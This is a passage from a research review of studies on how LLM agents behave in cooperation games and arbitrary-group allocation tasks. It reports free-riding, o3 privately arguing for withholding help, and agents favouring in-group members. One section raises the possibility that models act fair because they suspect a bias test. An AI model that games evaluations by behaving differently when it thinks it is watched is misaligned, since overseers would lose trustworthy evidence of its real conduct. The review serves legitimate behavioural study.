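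Newer models also differ widely from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69.0 to 71.5 percent for four models from Anthropic, and 1.5 to 6.3 percent for the two newest small models from OpenAI. The company that made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, its generation or whether it could reason. This suggests a company's training methods matter more than reasoning ability. Models that cooperated more did not demand less when bargaining, so even "cooperative" may be too broad a description of a model.

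### A game in which contributing can be pointless

A model that contributes might be responding to the situation, or it might contribute regardless. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities with a collective-risk game, which researchers originally designed to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*.

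If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each player keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). The group therefore does better on average by meeting the target when *p* is above one half, and by contributing nothing when it is below. When *p* is zero, a player who contributes only loses units, since there is no catastrophe to prevent and nobody else benefits.

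Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. They ran Grok and Qwen without reasoning. When six copies of the same model played together, Grok contributed far more than the other models, which each contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Human groups playing by the same rules had met the target in half their games at a risk of 90 percent and in none at 10 percent.

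Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk at all. Huynh and colleagues replaced phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, which made little difference. They then added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions out of 40 units. The last column shows what each model contributed after the pool had reached its target in a different test, where its partners always contributed 4.

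| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, neutral wording and stated goal | After the target was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 16.2 |

Most models could therefore stop contributing when the prompt gave them a reason to. But even with the stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low 7.7 units at 10 percent risk to the equal share at 90 percent (20.1). When Huynh and colleagues asked separately whether contributing or keeping would pay more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, yet under the original wording their contributions hardly changed with the risk. A strong aversion to losing everything might explain contributing at low risk, but it can't explain contributing at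 zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues then gave each model five scripted partners. The model's best response is to contribute nothing if the partners always contribute nothing, because the target is out of reach, or if they always contribute 4 units each, because they meet the target by themselves. If each partner always contributes 2 units, the model's best response is to contribute nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units when it is above.

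The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk accounted for at most 5 percent. If a player had always given the best response, risk would have accounted for half. The models therefore mostly paid an equal share by default and adjusted it to their partners in simple ways. Some of the waste may also have come from poor arithmetic, since the prompt listed past contributions but not the pool's total.

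Some games mixed different models. GPT-5.6 Luna free-rode when it played with five copies of Grok, contributing only 10.5 units. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen player joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group met its target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas all-Gemini groups always met it.

Qwen's failure to contribute in the last round was usually against its own interest, though it looks like greed in a log of contributions. If all six players have contributed equally, the pool holds 108 units before the last round. If the other five then contribute 2 each and Qwen contributes nothing, the pool ends at 118. Qwen keeps 22 units instead of 20 but loses them all with probability *p*, so it ends with 22 × (1 − *p*) on average. That is more than 20 only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the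 lowest risk at these tables was 10 percent. Qwen skipped the last round as often when the group needed its contribution as when it didn't, so it seems to have been responding to the round number.

On average, players who contribute less do better than others in their group, unless a catastrophe is certain to leave everyone with nothing. Qwen therefore became the most common model in a simulated population of six agents, where agents copied those that earned more. When the risk of catastrophe was 90 percent, groups in that population met the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between groups, Gemini became the most common model at moderate and high risk. Hendrycks' argument that competition selects for selfishness holds in the population of six but not in the population of 30, even though the models and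 the game were the same.

### Selfish and collective instructions

Many deployed agents will have instructions about whose interests to serve. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either selfish or collective strategies, using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model described a strategy in words, then translated it into code that could play many games without further calls to the model. An operator can also read such code before deploying it. The study collected 9,216 strategies for three games.

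The instructions greatly affected how often the models' strategies cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time and its selfish ones 8 percent. The figures were 67 and 9 percent for GPT, and 39 and 14 percent for Gemini. Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative in all three games, so users who give the same instruction to different models may get quite different behaviour.

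Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and collective strategies in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, the total earnings of Claude's and GPT's strategies fell sharply when the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40 percent, because many collective strategies cooperated only if enough others did. Gemini's strategies earned a good total even when all were selfish, because until the final round they cooperated much more than the other models' selfish strategies.

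Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total for the group and 100 the best, these were the results after 2,000 generations:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91 | 15 |

Selfish instructions dominated all three games in the large groups. Some small groups consisted entirely of collective strategies and did so well that users copied them. But group size also changes the incentives in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues doubled the pool regardless of group size, so a player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of 4 and only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, which could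 explain part of the collapse in cooperation.

### Egoistic and altruistic models

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, claim to have found two types of model, one egoistic by default and the other altruistic. In their simulation, 225 agents live in nine city blocks that hold up to 50 each. An agent is best off in a half-full block, and slightly better off in a block just over half full than in one equally far under. All 225 would be best off with 25 in each block.

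Suppose an agent moves from a block of 20 agents to a block of 30. Its satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88. But the 19 agents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each, and the 30 it joins lose 0.02 each, so total satisfaction falls by 1.28. Agents that make moves like this empty some blocks and crowd others.

Simulations with o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86 percent of the best possible total, and those with Qwen2.5-7B at 93 percent. Li and colleagues call these models "Adaptive Egoists" because a public message board made them less selfish in some respects. With the board, the share of moves that helped the group without benefiting the mover rose from zero to 22.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.3 to 2.7 percent for o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper calls "Altruistic Optimizers", reached the best possible total even without a message board. More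 than half of the moves by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped the group without benefiting the mover.

These types are unlikely to be fixed traits. DeepSeek-R1 is an altruist here, but Li and Shirado found that it never contributed to a public pool. One difference is that Li and colleagues told their agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's, so a model that followed the instruction closely would look altruistic. But o3-mini received the same instruction, and 54.5 percent of its moves lowered total satisfaction without harming o3-mini. The models seem to differ in how they balance the two aims, but a model's balance in one situation may not predict what it does in another.

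### Whether smarter models are more selfish

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning makes models favour their own gain over the group's. They suggest that training models to be helpful makes them generous by default, while the techniques behind reasoning come partly from programs built to win games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

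*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* draws a similar conclusion from a game in which contributions pay off only after the group has invested enough. Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper treats as the better reasoner, gradually moved towards free-riding, while Llama3-8B kept cooperating. But the two models come from different companies, so reasoning is only one of many possible causes of the difference.

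The other results are hard to reconcile with a general link between intelligence and selfishness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, gave up their own satisfaction for the common good in the migration simulation, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. Some generosity in models without reasoning may also have been habit. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B with no explicit reasoning cooperated in 100 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, however much of the game's history it saw. A model that starts to reason may abandon such a habit without becoming greedier.

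A narrower explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the action that pays it best. The model should then keep its money when keeping pays best, as in a single public goods game, and cooperate when cooperation pays best, as the newer models did in the harmony game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on self-interested agents that could gossip about one another. Reasoning models consistently defected in some settings. In others, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated 100 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 60 percent of the time in one game and 23 percent in another. Reasoning models also cooperated more when future rounds counted for more.

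*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still argued for withholding help in 39.3 percent of its private reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. o3 also wrote about "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the task had no market. It may have been imitating commercial negotiations in its training text, or it may have learned the habit from rewards in training. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents also did badly, but they hardly ever argued for withholding help and failed mostly through incompetence. A group's poor results are therefore weak evidence that its members are selfish.

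### Scores, worthless points and wording

A model may treat a money game as a request to score as many points as possible. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), one model described the public goods game as a "classic game theory scenario" and worked out the self-interested strategy. Li and Shirado gave their models no goal, but in one trial GPT-4o ended its reasoning with a step about maximising self-interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also stated no goal, but the history they showed each agent included its rank, which may have suggested a contest.

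If the models were only following what they took to be instructions, their free-riding isn't evidence of a self-interested motive. Li and Shirado's result would still hold as a finding about behaviour, because reasoning changed what Qwen3-30B did with the same prompt. The generous default that Huynh and colleagues found would also hold, because Claude Haiku 4.5 can't have been maximising its own payoff when it gave away 18 units for nothing. An experimenter could test the objection by telling reasoning models that only the group's total matters. Models that were free-riding because they misunderstood the task should then contribute. Huynh and colleagues tested only telling models to care about their own payoff.

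The points in these games were also worthless to the models. Whether a model kept them or gave them away therefore shows little about its greed or generosity, and overall contribution rates are a poor guide to what an agent would do with something it needed. Comparisons between models or prompts are more reliable because the points were worthless in every condition, though real stakes might change those comparisons too. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points, even though they had no value. A better test would let agents exchange points for computing time they needed to finish a task.

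Small changes in wording can also affect contributions. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two hints about splitting the target equally, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Grok's fell from 35.1 to 20.6 when they rephrased the prompt but kept every rule and both hints. One prompt is therefore not enough to judge either model's generosity. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units under every wording when there was a risk, so the wording does not explain its default.

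In Li and Shirado's public goods game and prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always option A. A model that tended to pick the first option would have looked generous, and reasoning might have weakened that tendency without making the model less generous. But reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, which has no lettered options. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested two of their models with changed rules and with the prompt rewritten as a story. Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated, and o1-mini still mostly defected.

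## Whether an arbitrary group label makes a model take sides

In the money games, a model usually had no information about the other players except what they had done. To test for tribalism, experimenters add a meaningless group name and see whether the model treats those who share it better, as Tajfel did with schoolboys. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) had already found patterns of bias between groups similar to those in people when 77 language models completed sentences with openings such as "We are". That gave some reason to expect favoritism, but the task didn't involve dividing anything between groups.

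### Dividing points between two strangers

In the simplest test, an agent divides points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Lee, who ran the Kappa and Tilon simulation, also ran a test of this kind in *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that Lee's agents favoured their own group in a single allocation, although the groups were arbitrary. Chen also cites work by Leng and Yuan in which the effect was stronger in more capable models.

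An allocation can show more than whether favouritism exists if the experimenter varies how much it harms outsiders. The experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) randomly assigns 64 agents to two groups of 32. Its three sets of options differ in how much the outsider loses for each point the insider gains, which is two points, one point or half a point. If *k* is that loss, the earlier utility formula implies that an agent will favour the insider when

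*a* > *k* × *b*

For example, the students in Chen and Li's experiment had an *a* of about 0.90 and a *b* of about 0.48 when they were ahead. Someone with those weights would favour the insider when *k* is one half or one, but not when it is two, because 2 × 0.48 is 0.96, which is more than 0.90. An agent that favours insiders at all three rates either cares more than twice as much about them as about outsiders or wants outsiders to lose. According to *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), this line of work shows that agents can be biased between groups when the prompt contains explicit "us-versus-them" cues.

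### Whose answer to believe

Group membership might also affect which claims an agent accepts. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a character to play and a question with one correct answer. Two other characters, only one of which resembled the model's own, then recommended different answers. The model saw both recommendations and chose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

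When both recommendations were wrong, the models tended to adopt the one from the character more similar to their own, and this tendency grew with the contrast between the two characters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o adopted the similar character's answer 4.3 percentage points more often than the other's when the contrast was slight. The gap was 20.8 points when one character was almost the same as GPT-4o's own and the other was completely unrelated. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the gap rose from zero to 35.5 points.

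Similarity also affected whether the models accepted correct answers. When the contrast between the characters was greatest, GPT-4o answered 52.8 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly if both characters were wrong, 58.0 percent if the unrelated character was right, and 87.0 percent if the similar character was right. The bias nearly disappeared when Lei and colleagues removed the character descriptions but kept the characters' answers.

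The effect was much smaller when only one character spoke. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time when it came from a similar character and 30.8 percent of the time when it came from a dissimilar one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5 and 72.6 percent. Qwen3-8B therefore usually conformed whether or not the character was similar, and similarity mattered mainly when it had to choose between two characters.

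These groups are not minimal, because the descriptions contain information about the characters. In a sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer who values logic. The similar character is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone might trust the data scientist more on a technical question. Lei and colleagues used varied characters, so the similar adviser was probably not the better qualified one in every case. A clearer test would have a model play an artist and see whether it prefers another artist's answers to an engineer's on engineering questions, because expertise could not explain that preference.

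Lei and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed more favouritism in subjects it was worse at, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and bias across 57 subjects. They conclude that a model falls back on identity when a question is hard. However, GPT-4o may be less sure of its answers in those subjects, and so more likely to give them up no matter who disagrees. Suppose three quarters of its switches to a wrong answer are to the similar character's answer. The gap between the two characters would then be 5 points if it gave up 10 percent of its correct answers, and 20 points if it gave up 40 percent. Part of the correlation could therefore appear even if GPT-4o relied on identity equally in every subject.

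Telling GPT-4o to judge answers only on correctness, and to ignore any similarity to whoever gave them, reduced the bias more than two longer procedures that made it argue both sides. An operator worried about this kind of favouritism can therefore start by adding a few sentences to the prompt, or leave out the descriptions altogether.

### When favouring one's group has a price

In the point-dividing experiments, an agent gives up nothing by favouring its group. Chen tested what happens when favouring the group requires a sacrifice. Each simulated society contains eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square, and Chen reshuffled the names for every society. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, while a log records who gave what to whom. The agents then make several one-off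 decisions, each in a separate call to the model that contains no record of the other decisions.

Chen controls what an agent sees before each decision. To measure the effect of the label alone, Chen withholds the log and compares the agent's choices with the group names visible and hidden:

label effect = (insider's points − outsider's points with names visible) − (the same difference with names hidden)

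If an agent splits the points 8 to 2 when it can see the names and 5 to 5 when it can't, the label effect is 6.

The task has two versions. In the first, the agent must give away all ten points, and the prompt includes the words "you receive nothing either way". In the second, the agent can also keep points, so each point it gives away leaves it with one fewer.

Chen ran both versions on fifteen models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless version. Among those twelve, Chen puts the median at about 6 points (the figures for individual models give 6.6), and it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. The effect fell in all twelve. The table shows some of the models:

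| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The last three models split the points evenly almost every time. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. All three are among the newest models in the experiment, but newer models were not consistently fairer, since GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest costless effect.

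Chen then changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time to find the cause of the effect. With the original prompt, agents gave all ten points to one recipient in 54 to 58 percent of trials. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced this to 25 percent. Nobody's payoff had changed, so a fixed preference for insiders can't explain the difference. Chen interprets this as the model acting out its group membership when it has a free choice between two recipients. When Chen added the option to keep points, no agent gave everything to one recipient. The agents kept about four points on average, and the label effect was about 2.6.

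The fall in the label effect overstates how much fairer the agents became. An agent that keeps eight points and gives the other two to an insider can have a label effect of only about 2, even though it gave the outsider nothing. With no history to go on, the models in the version where they could keep points kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten, which left far fewer to divide between insider and outsider.

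If the agents that kept four points and had a label effect of 2.6 treated both recipients alike when the names were hidden, they gave about 4.3 points to the insider and 1.7 to the outsider when the names were visible. Chen describes this as an almost even split, but that seems to understate the favouritism, since the insider got 72 percent of what the agents gave away. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1 mini's effect of 6.23 corresponds to 81 percent in the version where giving didn't reduce the agent's own points. Making agents give from their own points removes most of the favouritism measured in points, but it may remove far less of it measured as a share of what they give away.

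If a firm wants to know how far ahead its agents will put their own group, the points are the relevant measure. But agents that divide somebody else's budget, as a purchasing agent does, can't keep any of it, so the version in which they give up nothing is more realistic for them.

It is also unclear whether favouritism fell because the agent had to give up points. As in the money games, the points are worth nothing to a model, and the option to keep them also gives the agent a third way to allocate them. Chen could separate these explanations by replacing the option to keep points with an option to discard them. If favouritism fell just as much, the cause would be the extra option, since the agent gains nothing by discarding points.

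Chen rewrote the prompt in four ways, including one that said "team" instead of "group", and the label effect in the costly version stayed small with every model and wording. In the costless version, the effect varied by 3 to 5 points between wordings, and the word "team" pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum of 10. Changing the number of agents or groups made no difference to the label effect in tests on GPT-4.1 mini. These results resemble what Charness and colleagues found with people in the prisoner's dilemma.

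### Acting out a famous experiment

Tajfel's experiments are a standard part of psychology courses, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them and of how the subjects behaved. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that seemingly emergent behaviour among language models can't be distinguished from leakage, in which a model reproduces something from its training data. *The PIMMUR Principles*, an audit by Zhou and colleagues, found that 90 percent of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of validity. Chen cites both as reasons to doubt that group labels give models anything like a social identity.

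The objection can mean two things. A model might recognise the experiment and repeat the textbook result, in which case its answer is weak evidence of how it would behave at work, where nothing resembles the experiment. Or it might have picked up group loyalty from human writing in general, as the imitation hypothesis suggests. That would also be leakage in a sense, but the model would probably show the same loyalty at work, so the experiment would still be a useful warning.

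A model is more likely to recognize an experiment that closely copies a published one. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which is about designing agents to simulate human participants, recreates a 1996 study by Gagnon and Bourhis. It keeps the original's sample size of 94, the coin toss that assigned participants to groups, and the kind of allocation tables that Tajfel used. A close copy is appropriate for comparing agents with people, but agents that produce the human result may be reproducing it from their training data.

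Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how models respond when the prompt names the experiment they are in. The clearest result comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. Bose scripted the actors' answers and had GPT-OSS-120B answer after them. The model never followed the actors when the prompt described a routine group task, but it followed them in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer before giving the actors' answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

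This is strong evidence that a model can act out an experiment's known result when the prompt names the experiment, but it doesn't show that the model recognises an unnamed one. When Bose left out the name but kept Asch's lines and unanimous actors, the effect vanished. Even when the experiment was named, the effect could have come from the word "conformity" in the prompt, which a model might treat as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the task a false name, such as an anchoring study. If the model then behaved as people do in anchoring studies, that would show it was following the name rather than the task.

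Bose compared Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups with groups that had nonsense names and were formed by a coin flip. When the prompt named the study, GPT-OSS-120B gave insiders more than outsiders, with a gap of 22 to 25 percent of the total for the painter groups and 13 to 15 percent for the nonsense names. These ranges cover the model with no assigned character and with an agreeable one. More than half of the favouritism therefore remained without the familiar details, though the prompt still told the model what kind of study it was in.

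### Models that refuse to divide by group

In many of Bose's trials, GPT-OSS-120B refused to divide the points. With the study named and the painters as groups, it refused 23.8 percent of the time when it had no assigned character, 2.5 percent when given a one-sentence description of an agreeable character, and 1.9 percent when given a sceptical one. Naming the study raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the painters' groups but lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for the nonsense groups. Bose suggests that the name may have made it clear that the nonsense groups were part of a harmless exercise.

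The refusals make the favouritism figures hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the model would have done in those trials. Suppose it favours insiders by 22 percent of the total whenever it answers, and refuses 23.8 percent of the time. If it would have split the points evenly in the trials it refused, its overall favouritism is

0.762 × 22 = about 17 percent

If the model without a character would have given everything to insiders in the trials it refused, the figure is about 41 percent. If it would have given everything to outsiders, the figure is about −7 percent. Bose's benchmark for people, 35 percent, is inside this range, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model is more or less biased than a person. With a refusal rate of 2 percent, the same calculation gives a range of only about 4 points.

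An experimenter can easily miss such refusals. Bose's software at first counted them as badly formatted answers, because it searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Another study that discards unreadable answers could lose its refusals the same way. Its reported level of favouritism would then cover only the trials in which the model agreed to take part.

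A refusal is also weak evidence of fairness. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned in safety training to decline requests that look like discrimination, and a single sentence about its character made it comply. Operators usually assign their agents a role, so if any role has the same effect, which Bose did not test, deployed agents would rarely refuse.

### What survives the objection

The large label effect in tasks where agents cannot keep points is the result most open to doubt if models recognize the experiment. Tajfel's boys could not keep the money either, so these tasks resemble his experiment. Adding an option to keep points makes the prompt look more like an ordinary dictator game, so recognition would predict the drop in the label effect that Chen found. Whatever the reason, the drop shows that results from tasks without this option are a poor guide to what a label does when agents can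 keep points.

Recognition of the experiment is less of a problem for the finding that labels have a small effect when giving has a cost. A model reproducing Tajfel's result would show more favouritism, so the label's true effect might be even smaller. But a model that recognises a test of bias might instead take care to look fair. This could explain why GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models split evenly. These models were presumably also trained on text about Tajfel's experiment, and their results show that such training isn't enough to make a model reproduce his result. They don't show that these models would be impartial if they had no reason to suspect a test.

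The experiment by Lei and colleagues doesn't look much like Tajfel's, so it is unlikely that the models recognized his experiment and repeated its results. General imitation is a more plausible explanation. A model that plays a software engineer may choose the answer it expects such an engineer to choose, and people in its training text often trust those who resemble them. An agent with an assigned character could do the same in a real discussion, so the finding matters even if imitation explains it.

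Group bias can arise in agents that have no human text or behaviour to copy. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that start with no knowledge and learn from raw images through reinforcement learning. They developed biases based on arbitrary colours as they came to associate familiar visual patterns with reward, and the colours had no effect before the agents learned that connection. Enough good experiences with the other colour could overcome the bias, although unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

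Chen's reply to the leakage objection also depends on what the agents had experienced. When agents saw a scripted history in which their own group favoured the other one, they favoured the other group too, whereas a model reciting Tajfel's results would favour its own.

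## How a shared history produces group loyalty

A single decision can't show whether agents grow more loyal to a group as they deal with its members, so two studies let agents interact first. In Lee's simulation, agents labelled Kappa or Tilon interacted for 500 turns. Chen's agents divided points for ten rounds before making their final choices. In both studies, most models came to favour their own group, but Lee and Chen explain this differently.

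### Five hundred turns of compliments

In each turn of Lee's simulation, one of the twenty agents met another at random and chose one of six actions. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and criticism lowered it by 0.15. A neutral greeting changed nothing. The acting agent saw all its trust scores before it chose, so how others had treated it could affect its choice.

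Lee tested six small open models and ran each simulation 20 times. When the labels were hidden, agents trusted both groups almost equally, with a gap below 0.008 for every model. When the labels were visible, agents ended up trusting their own group more, with gaps ranging from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. Showing only the labels of the two agents in the current meeting preserved 34 to 80 percent of this effect.

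In another version, agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their turns. Psychologists have found that scarcity worsens conflict between human groups, but no model became significantly more biased. The limit also gave agents fewer chances to favour insiders, so this is a weak test of scarcity.

The trust gap widened throughout the 500 turns, but the agents need not have become more partial over time, because a constant bias would also have widened it. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times on average. With Falcon, one of the six models, a meeting between members of the same group raised trust by 0.021 more than a meeting between members of different groups. Multiplying the two numbers gives a final gap of about 0.055, and Lee measured 0.046. For all six models, the same calculation gives a gap at least as large as the measured one.

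One pair of turns shows the group label affecting an agent's behavior when trust is equal. A Qwen3 agent from Kappa had a trust score of 0.50 for each of its next two partners. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally but complimented the Kappa agent. In other runs, Qwen3 justified neutral greetings by saying that the groups were "rival", although the prompt mentioned no rivalry. It may have picked up that idea from human writing.

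Lee argues that standard audits, which count how often agents take each kind of action, would miss this bias. No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible. For Llama-3.1-8B, no action's share of the total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, yet its agents complimented insiders 11.9 points more often than outsiders. An auditor who knew the groups could find the bias by sorting the same log by whether the recipient was an insider or an outsider. Qwen3's agents, for example, gave outsiders a neutral greeting 30.1 points more often than insiders. The bias would be much harder to find if the auditor didn't know which labels the agents were responding to.

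Lee also told agents that the groups were competing and that a cohesive group could gain an advantage. The effect then shrank in four of the six models, which Lee takes as evidence that they hadn't simply been following an implied instruction to favour their group. But three of those four now complimented almost everyone, so their compliments could show little favouritism.

### Separating history from the label

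Lee's agents built up their history while the labels were in view, so the simulation can't show how much each contributed. Chen measured them separately. After ten rounds, each agent's log held about thirty entries, made up of its own ten decisions and about twenty gifts from others, with everyone's group noted. Chen then compared the agent's choices with and without this log:

history effect = (insider's points − outsider's points with the log) − (the same difference without it)

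Agents could see the group names in both cases. When agents could keep points for themselves, history added 3.77 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini, about twice as much as the label alone. History added about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, 2.45 points in GPT-4o, and less than one point in the other three.

When agents had to give everything away, a shared history usually added much less, because the label had already pushed many models close to the maximum. On GPT-5.6 Terra, it added less than half a point.

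Partiality grew with the number of rounds, faster in some models than in others. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra neared their maximum after only two rounds, while GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial after ten.

The effect also extended to strangers. Chen added one line to the log to say that two newcomers had joined, one in each group, and that neither had dealt with anyone. In 13 of 15 models, a history of dealing with other agents made the agent favour the newcomer from its own group. For GPT-4.1 mini, this effect was 3.49 points, almost as large as for familiar agents. The agents can't have been returning a favour, since the newcomers had never given them anything.

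Some of the history effect may come from agents giving away more points overall. On every model except GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-6 Astra, agents with a log kept at most 2.8 of their ten points, which is less than they kept without one. If an agent always gives four fifths of its gifts to the insider, the insider gets 1.8 points more than the outsider when the agent gives away 3 points, and 5.4 more when it gives away 9. Favouritism measured in points would triple even though the agent divided its gifts in the same proportions.

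The effect of history also depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for GPT-4o. It stayed above 2 points under all four wordings on nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those. But several of the stronger models give every point to insiders once there is a history, so their results can't show smaller differences. To measure these, Chen relies mainly on the GPT-4.x family, which includes the models most sensitive to wording.

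### Recognising individuals

Many agents continued to favour insiders when Chen hid the group labels after the ten rounds. The agents could still recognise individuals by their handles, such as A7, and look up their groups in the log, so this did not necessarily show a lasting group bias. Chen therefore gave the two candidates new handles and left the log unchanged. With the labels still hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 models. With the labels visible, new handles made little or no difference on 11 models and shifted favouritism on the others by at most 1.4 points.

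Chen presents this as a correction to Lee, but when labels were hidden, Lee's agents showed no bias because they never learned which group the others belonged to.

The test shows that an agent needs either a label or a familiar handle to play favourites, since even a very loyal agent would have to treat two candidates alike if it couldn't identify them. It doesn't show why the agent favours A7 once it recognises A7. The reason could be A7's generosity or its membership of the same group.

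### Histories written by the experimenter

Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted ones to find out what agents take from their history. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone shared evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group again favoured itself, except that one insider was consistently stingy to the agent and one outsider was consistently generous. The agent then divided points between those two.

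The table shows how many more points the insider received than the outsider, with group labels hidden and familiar handles visible:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone shared evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
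| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Assuming for simplicity that GPT-4.1 gave away all ten points, a difference of 6.42 after a partisan history means it gave about 8.2 points to the insider and 1.8 to the outsider. After an even history, the split was about 5.4 to 4.6. After a history in which its own group favoured the other side, it gave the insider 1.8 and the outsider 8.2. With a stingy insider and a generous outsider, it gave them about 4.2 and 5.8.

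All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so, and none favoured the insider by more than 1.6 points after an even history. Neither a fixed preference for insiders nor a general rise in generosity can explain these results.

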